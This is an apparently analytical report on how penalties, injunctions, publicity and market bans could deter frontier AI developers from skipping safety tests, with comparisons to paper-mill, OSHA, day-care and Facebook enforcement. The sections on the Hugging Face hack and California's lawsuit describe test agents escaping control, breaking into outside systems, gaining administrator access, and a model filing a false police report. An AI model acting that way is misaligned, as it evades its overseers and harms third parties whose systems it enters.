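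The 2.31% may also be wrong for a company this large. In the British study, larger companies lost a smaller share of their value, by about 0.3 percentage points for each doubling in size. A developer worth $500 billion is about four doublings above the median company in that sample, which would cut the loss to roughly 1.1%, or $5.5 billion. The relationship was weak, though, and disappeared in some versions of the analysis. AI developers, however, spend on research and have many intangible assets, and Karpoff and colleagues found some evidence in their misreporting cases that companies with either trait lost more, perhaps because their business depends more on trust.

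### OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack

The hack of July 2026 is an early, imperfect test of how much reputation a developer loses. No authority had found OpenAI in breach of a testing law, so any loss came from news of the incident. Evidence from other industries suggests that OpenAI would lose few customers, because the victim was another AI company. But businesses that gave OpenAI's agents access to their systems had reason to worry. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the models had broken in with a previously unknown exploit.

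Within two weeks, Nvidia had formed an alliance with dozens of companies to build open-source AI tools for cyber defence. Microsoft and SpaceX joined but OpenAI did not, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited*. Anthropic and Google, which had no part in the hack, were also missing. All three companies keep their leading models closed, which seems a better explanation for their absence than OpenAI's reputation. After many of the alliance's members had signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban models whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI and Google signed it too.

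PYMNTS's *Banks Bet on Open AI After OpenAI's Own Hack* (2026) advised banks to take notice of the incident, but a warning to customers doesn't show that any of them left. Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase have confirmed using Chinese open models for some of their work. Straight Arrow News gives cost as the reason, since those models are 60–90% cheaper than American ones.

Hugging Face used a Chinese model, GLM 5.2, to investigate the break-in because the safeguards on leading American models had blocked its analysis. A business that switched for that reason would be leaving because the American models were too restricted. A fall in OpenAI's sales after July could therefore have little to do with its safety record.

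Rising sales would be just as hard to interpret. If OpenAI's revenue rose from $12 billion in one quarter to $14 billion in the next but would have reached $15 billion without the hack, newspapers would report 17% growth even though the hack had cost the company $1 billion in sales. User numbers and funding-round valuations have the same problem, and valuations also reflect what investors expect from future models. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than eight weeks after the attack, so its release could have hidden a loss of customers.

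By the end of July, Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models, so a customer leaving OpenAI over the hack had one fewer obvious alternative. The damage to OpenAI's reputation may also have spread to companies that had done nothing wrong. Perrigo describes a campaign by AI companies to defend open models, because many people feared that these models would soon be able to carry out similar attacks. When the whole industry shares the loss of reputation, the developer that caused it has less reason to prevent the next incident.

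### Why share prices may not reveal the loss

OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies when these incidents came to light, so they had no daily share price for an event study. A researcher could look at a listed partner instead, but the effect would probably be too small to detect. Suppose a partner worth $3 trillion owns a $200 billion stake in a developer. If a scandal cuts the developer's value by 10%, the partner loses $20 billion, or about 0.7% of its own value.

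A finding against Alphabet or Meta would at least affect the company's own shares. But if those shares typically move by 1.5% a day for reasons unrelated to the market, they would have to fall about 5% more than market movements would explain over three days before researchers could confidently rule out chance. For a company worth $3 trillion, that is $150 billion, so researchers could miss a loss of tens of billions of dollars. To detect a 1% loss, they would need about 25 similar findings, and there are only a handful of large developers.

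Rivals' share prices could help show whether customers are moving from one developer to another or losing trust in AI models generally. Rivals' shares should rise on the news if customers are switching, and fall too if they are losing trust.

### Staff and insurers

Employees may care more than customers about harm to outsiders. A researcher who joined a company because of its safety promises might resign over a skipped pathogen test that no customer noticed. If 20 researchers left and each cost $5 million to replace, the developer would lose $100 million, just enough to deter the $20 million breach in the table when the chance of punishment is 20%. Staff can also learn of a breach on their own, so this loss doesn't depend on a public finding. However, the people who resign may be those most likely to notice or report the next breach, in which case their departure would lower the chance of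 detection.

Insurers have a financial reason to care about harm to outsiders, because they pay when outsiders sue. Suppose a developer has $1 billion of liability cover, and a finding that it skipped tests raises the insurer's estimate of the yearly chance of a full claim from 1% to 2%. The fair premium rises by $10 million a year, ten times California's maximum penalty for one violation. A developer that doesn't buy this cover avoids the increase. Insurers also have no reason to charge for damage above the policy limit, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would be above it.

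### Data that would settle the question

Contract renewals would be the best evidence of how customers respond to a finding against a developer. Researchers could compare the developer's renewals before and after the finding with its rivals' renewals over the same months. They could then separate businesses that give AI agents access to their own systems from those that use models only to draft text or answer questions. If customers care mainly about their own safety, renewals should fall in the first group and hardly change in the second. If they care about honesty, renewals should fall in both groups after a false safety claim.

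Researchers could measure how staff and insurers respond to a finding of breach by tracking resignations, rejected job offers and insurance quotes, provided they allow for rivals' pay offers and industry-wide changes in premiums. Developers and insurers hold most of these data and have little reason to publish them. State attorneys general could make the effect of a finding easier to measure by announcing the breach and the penalty on the same day, as British regulators used to do.

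## What court orders and market bans add to fines

A company can pay a fine and carry on, but an order to stop costs it sales for as long as the order lasts. California sought a court order against OpenAI in November 2026, and the European Commission can ask a provider to take a model off the market. Such measures could cost a developer hundreds of times as much as a state penalty, but they will deter it only if it expects a court or regulator to use them.

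### The cost of a 30-day halt

The cost of a halt rises with a company's revenue without any formula in the statute. If a court stops one product for 30 days, the developer loses roughly

H = (30 ÷ 365) × R × s × m,

where R is annual revenue, s the share of revenue from that product and m the share of those sales left as profit. The table assumes annual revenue of $70 billion and a 50% profit margin. Its last column shows how likely a halt would have to be to offset the $72 million that this developer might gain by releasing a model two weeks early.

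| Share of revenue from the halted product | Profit lost in 30 days | As a share of turnover | Chance of a halt needed to offset a $72 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $144 million | 0.21% | 50% |
| 20% | $575 million | 0.82% | 13% |
| 50% | $1.44 billion | 2.05% | 5% |
| 100% | $2.88 billion | 4.11% | 2.5% |

Even for the smallest product, five hours of lost profit from a halt would equal California's $1 million cap, and 15 hours would equal the $3 million that New York and Illinois allow for a repeat violation. But the EU's maximum fine, 3% of revenue, would be $2.1 billion for this developer, so a 30-day halt would cost more than the fine only if the product brought in over 73% of the developer's revenue.

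The true cost could be higher. If a product brought in 20% of revenue and a tenth of its customers left for a year, the developer would lose another $700 million, more than it lost during the halt. It might also have to keep paying for data centres under long contracts. But it could use the idle chips to train its next model, which would recover some of the loss and might even help it in a race with other developers.

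### Taking away the lead

A ban on sales may therefore leave a developer's lead intact, while an order to stop training takes the lead away directly. Gan's model of three evenly matched companies gives a rough idea of how long such an order would have to last to deter a developer. If one company skips a two-week test undetected, its chance of winning the market rises from 33.3% to about 34.1%. If it is caught and a court stops its development for 30 days, it ends up 16 days behind its rivals, and its chance falls to about 32.4%.

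On those figures, a 30-day order deters the breach if the developer thinks it has a little under a 50% chance of being caught and stopped. If the chance is 20%, the order has to last about ten weeks. Neither result depends on the market's value, because the company's gain and loss are both shares of that value. The fine needed to deter the breach, however, rises with the market's value.

The calculation assumes that the court issues its order before the race ends and that rivals keep working. If a court stopped all three companies at once, none would fall behind the others, and the order would deter them only through lost sales.

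### California's case against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* calls this the first state lawsuit specifically about the attacks that OpenAI's agents allegedly carried out during testing. The defendants are OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 others whom the state may name later.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the July attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI left out or removed safeguards it builds into its released models, then ran the experimental versions in a flawed testing environment. The state also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.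 As evidence of poor monitoring, the state cites OpenAI's statement that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

Bonta claims under the Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising close monitoring and secure test environments while failing to follow its own internal policies. According to IBTimes UK, he also claims under this law that the company allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission.

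The second claim, public nuisance, concerns harm to a whole community or many people at once and doesn't depend on what OpenAI promised. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that unsafe testing could do more harm to companies, public bodies and people online than good to society. But a developer has to remove some safeguards to learn what a model can do, so the court may need to consider the value of the tests separately from how OpenAI contained them.

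Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". That figure comes from OpenAI's own reports of losing control of its agents, and nobody has confirmed 80 separate attacks. The incidents the state describes include intrusions into code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health data. The state also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

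The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Mint reports that in September, by contrast, OpenAI had published a framework for disclosing incidents, in which it promised to lean towards transparency.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests models. He also asks for restitution, which would return money that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, and disgorgement, which would make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He seeks civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. In its announcement of the case, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office argues that the public should not bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

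OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that act against its instructions. He said the company would keep working with the Attorney General's office.

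On 22 November Bonta defended the suit in his weekly newsletter, writing that OpenAI had put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court had ruled on either claim by then, so the complaint's contents were still allegations.

### Why the state may have avoided SB 53

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's section on public nuisance, but not SB 53. Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*, a compliance blog post, also treats the case as one about general law rather than an AI statute. SB 53 could still support the unfair competition claim, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices, which would include a breach of SB 53. But Bonta requests the Unfair Competition Law's $2,500 penalties, and SB 53's cap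 is 400 times as high.

The most likely reason is that SB 53 doesn't fit the facts well. State officials said the Hugging Face hack fell below the law's threshold for reporting an incident. A failure to follow internal policies breaches SB 53 only if those policies were part of OpenAI's published framework, and proving that could lead to the same arguments over wording as in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. A claim that a testing environment was secure might not count as a statement about catastrophic risk. SB 53 also excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

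SB 53 does not authorize injunctions for breaches of its main duties, but Bonta can seek one under both of the laws he chose. This power matters more than the difference in penalties. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations and held both named defendants liable, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for one violation. If it instead counted a violation for each of the roughly 700 agents that allegedly took part in the Hugging Face attack, the total would be $3.5 million. The state could obtain a much larger sum by counting misled customers, but it would then have to prove which customers OpenAI's statements reached.

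Bonta may also not yet have the evidence for an SB 53 claim. If OpenAI's records show that it broke a promise in its framework, he could ask to add the claim later.

### How much disgorgement adds

Disgorgement has no fixed cap, because the amount depends on what the company gained. It still doesn't deter a breach by itself unless punishment is certain. A developer that gives up its gain, b, and also pays a penalty, F, with probability p, complies when

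p × (b + F) ≥ b.

To deter a breach that gains a developer $20 million and has a 20% chance of being punished, the penalty has to be $80 million with disgorgement, compared with $100 million without it. If disgorgement is the only sanction, a developer that gains $72 million at the same odds keeps $57.6 million on average, because it loses only the gain if it is caught and nothing if it isn't.

The court would also have to decide which profits came from the misconduct. OpenAI earns nothing directly from a testing environment, so any profits would have to come from models it developed there. Suppose a developer with $70 billion in annual revenue gets 5% of it from such a model and keeps half of that as profit. If unsafe testing saved two weeks, the profit from the early release would be about $67 million. If the court decided that the company could not lawfully have developed the model that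 way, the profit would be $1.75 billion for each year the model was on sale.

### Other attempts to stop or change AI products

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, more than five months before California did. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the case has ten counts and seeks an injunction, damages, disgorgement and up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General's Office relies mainly on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and also brings common-law claims. Naming Altman personally puts pressure on a decision-maker, whereas a penalty against the company falls on its shareholders.

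In September, Florida asked for a bar on releasing new models without outside oversight. That would be milder than halting an existing product, since current customers would keep what they already use. It would also remove much of the reason to skip a test, because if an overseer required the test before release, skipping it would only delay approval.

Eight states sued over ChatGPT in October, saying it harms children and gives adults dangerous advice, including encouragement to hurt themselves or others, the Associated Press reports. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children and would keep improving the model. A court could order changes to ChatGPT without affecting how OpenAI tests experimental models, so these cases add little to the penalties for skipping a test. An order to halt ChatGPT completely would add more, because it is one of OpenAI's best-known products.

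On 12 November, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofit groups, including the consumer advocates Public Citizen, asked a California court to stop conduct by Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they request no money and argue that the companies cannot reliably control their AI systems and have no realistic plan to prevent further harm.

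To show that the danger is not limited to OpenAI, the groups cite a false report that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia's police. They also quote a warning from Anthropic's amended share registration of 10 November that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If the warning is right, courts could not rely on damages to compensate victims, which strengthens the case for acting before such an incident.

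Unlike Bonta, the nonprofit groups are private plaintiffs, who generally have to show under the Unfair Competition Law that the practice cost them money or property. Fear of a future catastrophe may not satisfy a judge. Another nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, brought a narrower claim in September, suing OpenAI under California's law against unauthorised computer access, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Sues OpenAI Over Rogue AI Agent Hacks* (2026).

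A demand from an attorney general can also influence a developer before any lawsuit. In August, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to stop the tests behind the hack and claimed that it might have broken state and federal laws, including consumer protection and privacy statutes, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI could ignore the letter without being in contempt of court, but that could make a lawsuit more likely.

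### Taking a model off the market

The European Commission can act without first winning a lawsuit. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also ask the provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about that risk. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may hold talks with the provider, and the Commission can make the provider's promises binding.

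These options let the Commission begin with a moderate demand. It might, for example, ask a provider to switch off an agent's internet access in the EU until the provider finished a missing test, but leave the rest of the model on sale. If the provider refused, the Commission could still demand a full withdrawal.

If a provider ignores a request to take a model off the market, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover, the same ceiling as for the original breach. Suppose the model's European sales make up 10% of the provider's turnover and half of those sales are profit. That profit would cover the maximum fine in about seven months. The provider could come out ahead by keeping the model on sale for longer than that, unless the Commission could fine it again for continuing to refuse. But many business customers would probably avoid a model that the Commission had ordered off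 the market.

From 2027, a large frontier developer may not operate in Illinois without a current disclosure statement, a condition that resembles a market ban. But the penalty is $1,000 a day, which a developer with $70 billion in annual revenue takes in within half a second. The developer can also end the ban by filing the statement, whether or not it has run its safety tests. The condition would have more force if Illinois persuaded a court to order an unregistered developer to stop operating, although the Act contains no injunction clause.

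### Whether a threat to stop a developer is credible

Judges have good reason to hesitate before stopping a widely used service. If a developer skipped one test on a model that hospitals and small businesses rely on, an immediate halt would hurt customers who did nothing wrong, and the missing test might show no danger. A judge could instead let existing customers keep using the model but bar new releases, or allow ordinary use but stop risky experiments.

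California's demands are easier to grant for this reason. An order about how OpenAI tests unreleased models would interrupt few of its customers' services, but it could still slow the next model and reduce any lead gained through unsafe testing. The order would work best if the judge described the required safeguards precisely, because an order simply to test "safely" could cause the same disputes as a vague promise in a framework.

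Court orders can also come too late. The Los Angeles Times reports that Bonta sued four months after the Hugging Face attack and that OpenAI had already announced stronger safeguards in August, including better-isolated test environments. OpenAI could argue that an injunction is no longer necessary. Bonta could answer that he doesn't yet know the full extent of the problem because the company has withheld details. If the case takes years, the models involved may be obsolete before it ends, and any commercial advantage from developing them faster may already have been decisive.

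A preliminary injunction, which a judge can grant before trial, would reduce this delay. The state would normally have to persuade the judge that it was likely to win and that waiting would do more harm than acting. It would have a stronger case if the experiments could let agents break into outside systems again than if the violation were a paperwork breach that ended months ago.

Governments have financial reasons to avoid a long halt. According to the Los Angeles Times, California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. That investment helped turn a state budget deficit into a projected surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but shutting down a leading developer would put far more of that investment at risk than the lawsuit did.

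Officials may also worry that rivals in other states or countries would use the time to catch up. OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has some merit here, since an order against it alone would help Anthropic, Google and the others. The nonprofit groups' case avoids that problem by naming all five companies. But an order in that case wouldn't bind developers abroad, and a judge may be even less willing to halt most of an industry than one company.

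A severe threat that hardly anyone expects a court to carry out may deter less than a moderate one. The table uses the same developer, with $70 billion in revenue. The probabilities in it are assumptions that include the chance that the authorities find the breach, and they fall as the orders become more drastic.

| Order after a breach | Cost to the developer | Chance of the order | Average cost |
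|---|---|---|---|
| Run the missing test without stopping sales | $5 million | 15% | $750,000 |
| Halt a product with 5% of revenue for 30 days | $144 million | 8% | $11.5 million |
| Halt a product with 50% of revenue for 30 days | $1.44 billion | 0.5% | $7.2 million |
| Halt every product for 30 days | $2.88 billion | 0.1% | $2.9 million |

The halt to a small product deters most, even though a halt to every product would cost the developer 20 times as much. On average, all four orders cost the developer more than the $200,000 expected from a $1 million penalty with a 20% chance of punishment, but far less than the $72 million that an early release might be worth. If waiting for the test only postponed the developer's sales, releasing early would gain it about $5.3 million, and the halt to a small product would deter the breach.

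Authorities can seek both a court order and a fine, so a developer has reason to fear both. A moderate order also makes the threat of a stricter one more credible. If a company disobeys an order to fix its test environment, a judge can hold it in contempt and has a much better reason to stop the tests altogether.

### Rulings that would settle the question

In California, a preliminary injunction against OpenAI's testing would show that a state can act before a developer gains most of the benefit of breaking the law. The terms of the injunction would matter as much as the decision to grant it. An order that stopped certain experiments until an outside expert approved the test environment could delay a new model, while an order that only required safeguards OpenAI had already adopted would change little. If the judge refused the injunction because OpenAI had improved its safeguards after the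 attack, developers would learn that they can often avoid an order by fixing a problem once it becomes public.

A ruling on the nuisance claim would show whether states can stop dangerous testing when a developer has made no false statement and broken no promise. The court's approach to disgorgement would mainly affect how much money developers could lose, which would be far more if the court counted all the profits from a model and not just those from releasing it sooner.

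Florida's motion raises the more direct question of whether a judge can make outside oversight a condition of release. If a court granted the motion and a higher court upheld the order, other states could ask for the same condition without passing new laws. In Europe, the closest equivalent would be a Court of Justice decision on a request to withdraw a model. The court would have to decide how much evidence of danger the Commission needs and whether a provider that keeps refusing can be fined more than once.

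## What fines have done to the conduct of other large companies

No developer has yet paid a penalty under an AI testing law, so the evidence on how fines change conduct comes from other industries. In one American study of paper mills, fairly small fines sharply reduced pollution violations, and most of the reduction was at mills that had not been fined. The effect of Facebook's $5 billion penalty is harder to judge, because the penalty came with an order that forced the company to reorganise.

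### One fine and 217 paper mills

American paper mills discharge wastewater under permits that limit how much pollution it may contain. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) uses records on 217 large mills from 1988 to 1996. Each mill had to report its discharges every month, and inspectors visited about once a year. The records contain 423 violations and 24 fines averaging $48,000. Mills received about one fine for every 18 violations, so a violation cost a mill roughly $2,700 in fines on average.

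After a regulator fined one mill, the chance of a violation anywhere in the state fell by about two-thirds over the next year. The other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill. In a state with 20 mills, this would cut the number of mill-months in violation from about five a year to fewer than two. The effect on the other mills faded to about 27% in the second year.

Shimshack and Ward think that mills didn't know how likely their regulator was to punish a violation, and raised their estimate when a neighbour was fined. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect, even though regulators issued 44 of them. The orders were administrative orders to comply, much milder than a court order that stops a company's sales.

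The mills reported their own pollution, but Shimshack and Ward found no sign that fear of fines led them to falsify their figures instead of cleaning up. Recently fined mills reported similar compliance whether or not an inspector was present, and an employee who falsified a report could go to prison. Probably little of the fall in violations came from regulators fining mills after unusually bad spells that would have ended anyway. Such spells lasted about three months at most, and fines came more than five months after the violation on average.

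Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, reviewed the wider research and concluded that enforcement reduces emissions as well as violations. However, some research on water pollution by companies under the same federal law has found little evidence of deterrence.

The mills' gains from breaking the rules may also have been small. Companies can often prevent water violations through better maintenance and staff training, without buying new equipment, according to Resources' *Improving Clean Water Act Enforcement*. If a violation saves a mill only a few thousand dollars, a modest rise in the expected sanction is enough to deter it. A late incident report at an AI developer is a similar kind of breach, unlike a skipped test that brings forward $72 million in profit.

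### Whether size or likelihood matters more

Under Becker's condition, doubling the chance of punishment deters a company as much as doubling the penalty, but real companies may respond more to one than the other.

Shimshack and Ward estimated that a 1% larger fine reduced the chance of a violation in the state by about 0.11%. If that relationship held for much larger increases, a fine ten times as large would reduce violations by about 22%. But they counted years without a fine as fines of zero, so the estimate partly reflects the effect of imposing any fine at all. With just 24 fines, they had little chance of separating that effect from the effect of a fine's size.

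Hazardous-waste enforcement provides a more direct test of whether larger penalties deter violations. Arfmann (1991), in *The Double Jeopardy Problem Inherent in RCRA Enforcement*, reports critics' complaints that the US Environmental Protection Agency set penalties too low to offset what companies gained by breaking the waste rules. The agency revised its penalty policy in October 1990 to remove that gain. Stafford (2002), in *The Effect of Punishment on Firm Compliance with Hazardous Waste Regulations*, found that violations fell only modestly after penalties rose roughly tenfold.

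Companies may have responded weakly because they largely ignore the size of a penalty, because they thought they were unlikely to pay, or because regulators became more reluctant to impose the larger sums. Shimshack and Ward point out that Stafford's data did not include the penalties regulators actually imposed, so she could not distinguish between these explanations.

Other evidence is mixed. Some studies of crime find that the likelihood of punishment matters more than its severity, but laboratory experiments have found the opposite, and *Certainty of Punishment* notes that earlier field studies of regulation had not formally compared the two. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of many studies of corporate crime. It found little consistent effect from punitive sanctions alone and the clearest effect from combinations of measures, such as regular inspections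 with sanctions and advice.

Raising the cap alone seems like a weak reform for the state AI laws. Increasing California's cap from $1 million to $10 million would change little if developers still believed that nobody would discover a skipped test. Better detection would not be enough either if the cap stayed at $1 million.

### Publicising a violation

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts inspect fewer than 1% of the workplaces they regulate each year. In 2009, OSHA began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications whenever an inspection led to a penalty above a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compares how the penalised companies' neighbours behaved after fines just above and just below the cutoff. The fines were nearly equal, so a difference in behaviour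 would come from the publicity.

A press release led to 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. In the study's December 2017 draft, Johnson (2017) reports this as 1.7 fewer violations per workplace, along with fewer serious injuries. Smaller effects reached workplaces up to 50 kilometres away.

Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. An earlier draft gave a figure of at least 40, so the estimate depends heavily on its assumptions, including the number of similar workplaces nearby. Johnson explained in *Regulation by Shaming* (Safety+Health, 2020) that after a typical press release, OSHA carried out about 311 inspections of other workplaces in the same industry within 31 miles.

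Publicity improved compliance only where workers could act on it. Compliance rose substantially in places with strong unions, even at workplaces without a union, but didn't improve at all where unions were weak. Business customers can react too. Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA issued a press release about the manufacturer, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. A former head of OSHA told Johnson that company lawyers had said their clients feared the press releases more than the fines.

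These results fit the evidence that companies' reputations suffer more when they wrong people they deal with, since a safety violation endangers their own workers. An AI developer that skips a pathogen test mainly endangers strangers, so publicity would have to deter it through employees who object.

### A fine that increased lateness

Small fines can also make conduct worse. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late, a teacher had to stay with their children. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random began fining parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) for arriving more than ten minutes late. The other four did not introduce a fine.

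| Average number of late arrivals per centre each week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8 | 10 |
| During the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16 | 9 |
| After the centres dropped the fine (weeks 17–20) | 19 | 8 |

Lateness doubled in the day-care centres that fined parents for it, and stayed high after they dropped the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. One is that parents had not known what would happen if they were late too often, and the fine convinced them that nothing worse would follow. The other is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they should not abuse, and the fine made them see it as a service they could buy. The fine was an attractive price for that service, since a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

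Either explanation could apply to the largest AI developers. Until 2026 their safety frameworks were mostly voluntary promises, and breaking one risked an unpredictable public reaction. A $1 million cap on penalties puts a price on breaking one. A product manager might then compare $1 million with the cost of a two-week delay and conclude that the company could afford to break the promise.

The first explanation is weaker for AI, however. The parents had good reason to think the fine was the only consequence, but the state AI laws leave other remedies in place, such as the general statutes under which California sued OpenAI. A developer that assumes a breach can cost it no more than $1 million would be wrong, though it could still act on that belief until a court corrected it.

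The mills show that small fines don't always backfire. Mill managers already knew that exceeding a permit was illegal, so they took a fine as a sign that the regulator was serious, not as the price of something that had been a favour. Gneezy and Rustichini expected that a large enough fine would have reduced parents' lateness.

### Facebook's $5 billion penalty

Facebook, which became Meta in 2021, is closer in size to an AI developer than the mills and day-care centres were. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) completed a settlement over charges that Facebook had misled its users about privacy. The company paid no money. It agreed not to mislead users again, to set up a privacy programme and to have an outside firm assess the programme every two years for 20 years.

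A few years later, a researcher used a quiz app to collect data from people who installed it and from their Facebook friends, then passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook estimated that this could have affected up to 87 million people. The company learned of the transfer in 2015, but the FTC announced an investigation only in March 2018, after former insiders and journalists exposed its scale.

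The accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's privacy controls for the two years to February 2017 and reported that they were working effectively. Auditors in Illinois could likewise approve a company's procedures and still miss a serious failure.

In July 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order, partly by misleading users about their ability to stop friends' apps from collecting their data. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion. A 3% ceiling like the one in the EU's AI Act would have limited the penalty to about $1.7 billion.

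At the time, the FTC could seek up to $42,530 for each violation of an order, so $5 billion equals the maximum penalty for more than 117,000 violations. No court had to decide how to count the violations because the case was settled. A state attorney general with strong evidence might also get more from a settlement than a court would be sure to award, if the developer feared that the court would count many violations.

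Facebook's shares rose 1.8% on 12 July 2019, when newspapers reported that the FTC had approved a $5 billion settlement with the company. The rise added roughly $10 billion to Facebook's value, twice the penalty, though the wider market also rose slightly. Facebook had told investors in April to expect a penalty of $3 billion to $5 billion, so the share price already reflected most of the cost, and the rise doesn't show that the penalty cost them nothing. Investors may also have feared stricter limits on Facebook's use of data than the settlement imposed. But they clearly didn't think the settlement would damage the business much, and revenue grew 27% in 2019.

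The settlement also required Facebook to create an independent privacy committee on its board, review the privacy risks of every new product before launch and give its outside assessor more power. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had to certify compliance personally and could face civil or criminal penalties for a false certification. These terms put pressure on managers as well as shareholders.

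Meta said in January 2025 that it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019. If that figure is right, the programme has cost more than the penalty, although Meta would have had to spend some of that money anyway to comply with European privacy law.

It is less clear whether Meta now keeps its promises. In May 2023 the FTC accused it of failing to comply fully with the order that came out of its 2019 settlement. The FTC said the outside assessor had found gaps in Meta's privacy programme, and alleged that Meta had misled parents about who could contact their children through its Messenger Kids app. Some of the alleged conduct predated the settlement. Meta rejected the accusations and called them a political stunt.

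The case can't show how much the penalty deterred Facebook, because nobody can observe what the company would have done without it. The earlier order carried no penalty and did not prevent the first breach, which is consistent with the weak effect of formal orders on the mills. The later order came with a $5 billion penalty and led Facebook to add staff, reviews and spending, but the regulator still alleged further breaches within four years.

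### Differences between paper mills and AI developers

The mill study gives the strongest evidence that one fine can change how a whole industry behaves, but its setting differs from frontier AI in almost every way that could affect the result.

| | Paper mills | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies or sites | 217 mills | A handful of companies |
| What counts as a breach | A monthly figure above a permitted limit | Often a judgement about the developer's own wording |
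| Routine outside checks | About one inspection a year | None under state law until the Illinois audits start in 2028 |
| What the company reports | Its own discharges, every month | Risk summaries, transparency reports and incidents |
| Earlier penalties to learn from | 24 fines in nine years | None under the testing laws |

The small number of AI developers limits how much good a single penalty can do. Johnson (2022) estimated in a later presentation that workplaces within 50 kilometres improved 75% as much as they would have if OSHA had inspected each one. Across about 280 similar workplaces nearby, that is equivalent to 210 inspections. The same effect on five rival AI developers would be equivalent to about four inspections. Those four could still matter more than 210 workplace inspections, because each developer's models reach so many people.

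Large AI developers should learn of fines against each other quickly. Their lawyers would read the first judgment under SB 53 on the day it came out, whereas a mill manager might never hear about a fine on the other side of the state. Manufacturers also seem to pay attention to fines against other firms. In a survey of 233 manufacturing firms by Thornton and colleagues, described in Johnson's draft, firms that could recall more penalties against others were more likely to say they had improved their own environmental performance. But this may be because firms that already cared about compliance remembered more cases.

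Other companies find it harder to learn from a fine when the requirement is loosely worded. When a regulator fined a mill for exceeding its limit, another mill could check its own meter against its limit. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex involves the term "long-range autonomy". If a court penalises a developer for inadequate safeguards against a model with that capability, a rival whose framework uses different words may decide that the ruling doesn't apply to it. A rival could also rewrite its framework to avoid the term.

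### What a first penalty could teach

Developers would learn from a first penalty whether the state will pursue a breach to the end and how the court counts violations. The table shows how much the expected sanction would rise, for penalties of different sizes, if developers raised their estimate of the chance that a breach is punished from 5% to 20% after seeing a rival pay.

| Size of the penalty | Expected sanction before | Expected sanction after | A breach it would newly deter |
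|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $50,000 | $200,000 | Skipping a cheap test that saves $100,000 and doesn't bring sales forward |
| $100 million (100 violations at California's cap) | $5 million | $20 million | Skipping a $5 million test when waiting would only postpone sales |
| $500 million (an EU fine) | $25 million | $100 million | Releasing a model two weeks early for a gain of $72 million |

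A small first penalty could also weaken deterrence. If a court treated a skipped pathogen test as one minor violation and imposed a $200,000 penalty, developers would learn that the state was willing to sue but also that breaking a promise cost little. They might then behave more like the parents in Haifa than the mill managers. An attorney general therefore has a reason to choose a first case with clear evidence and several separate violations, even if that case takes longer to prepare.

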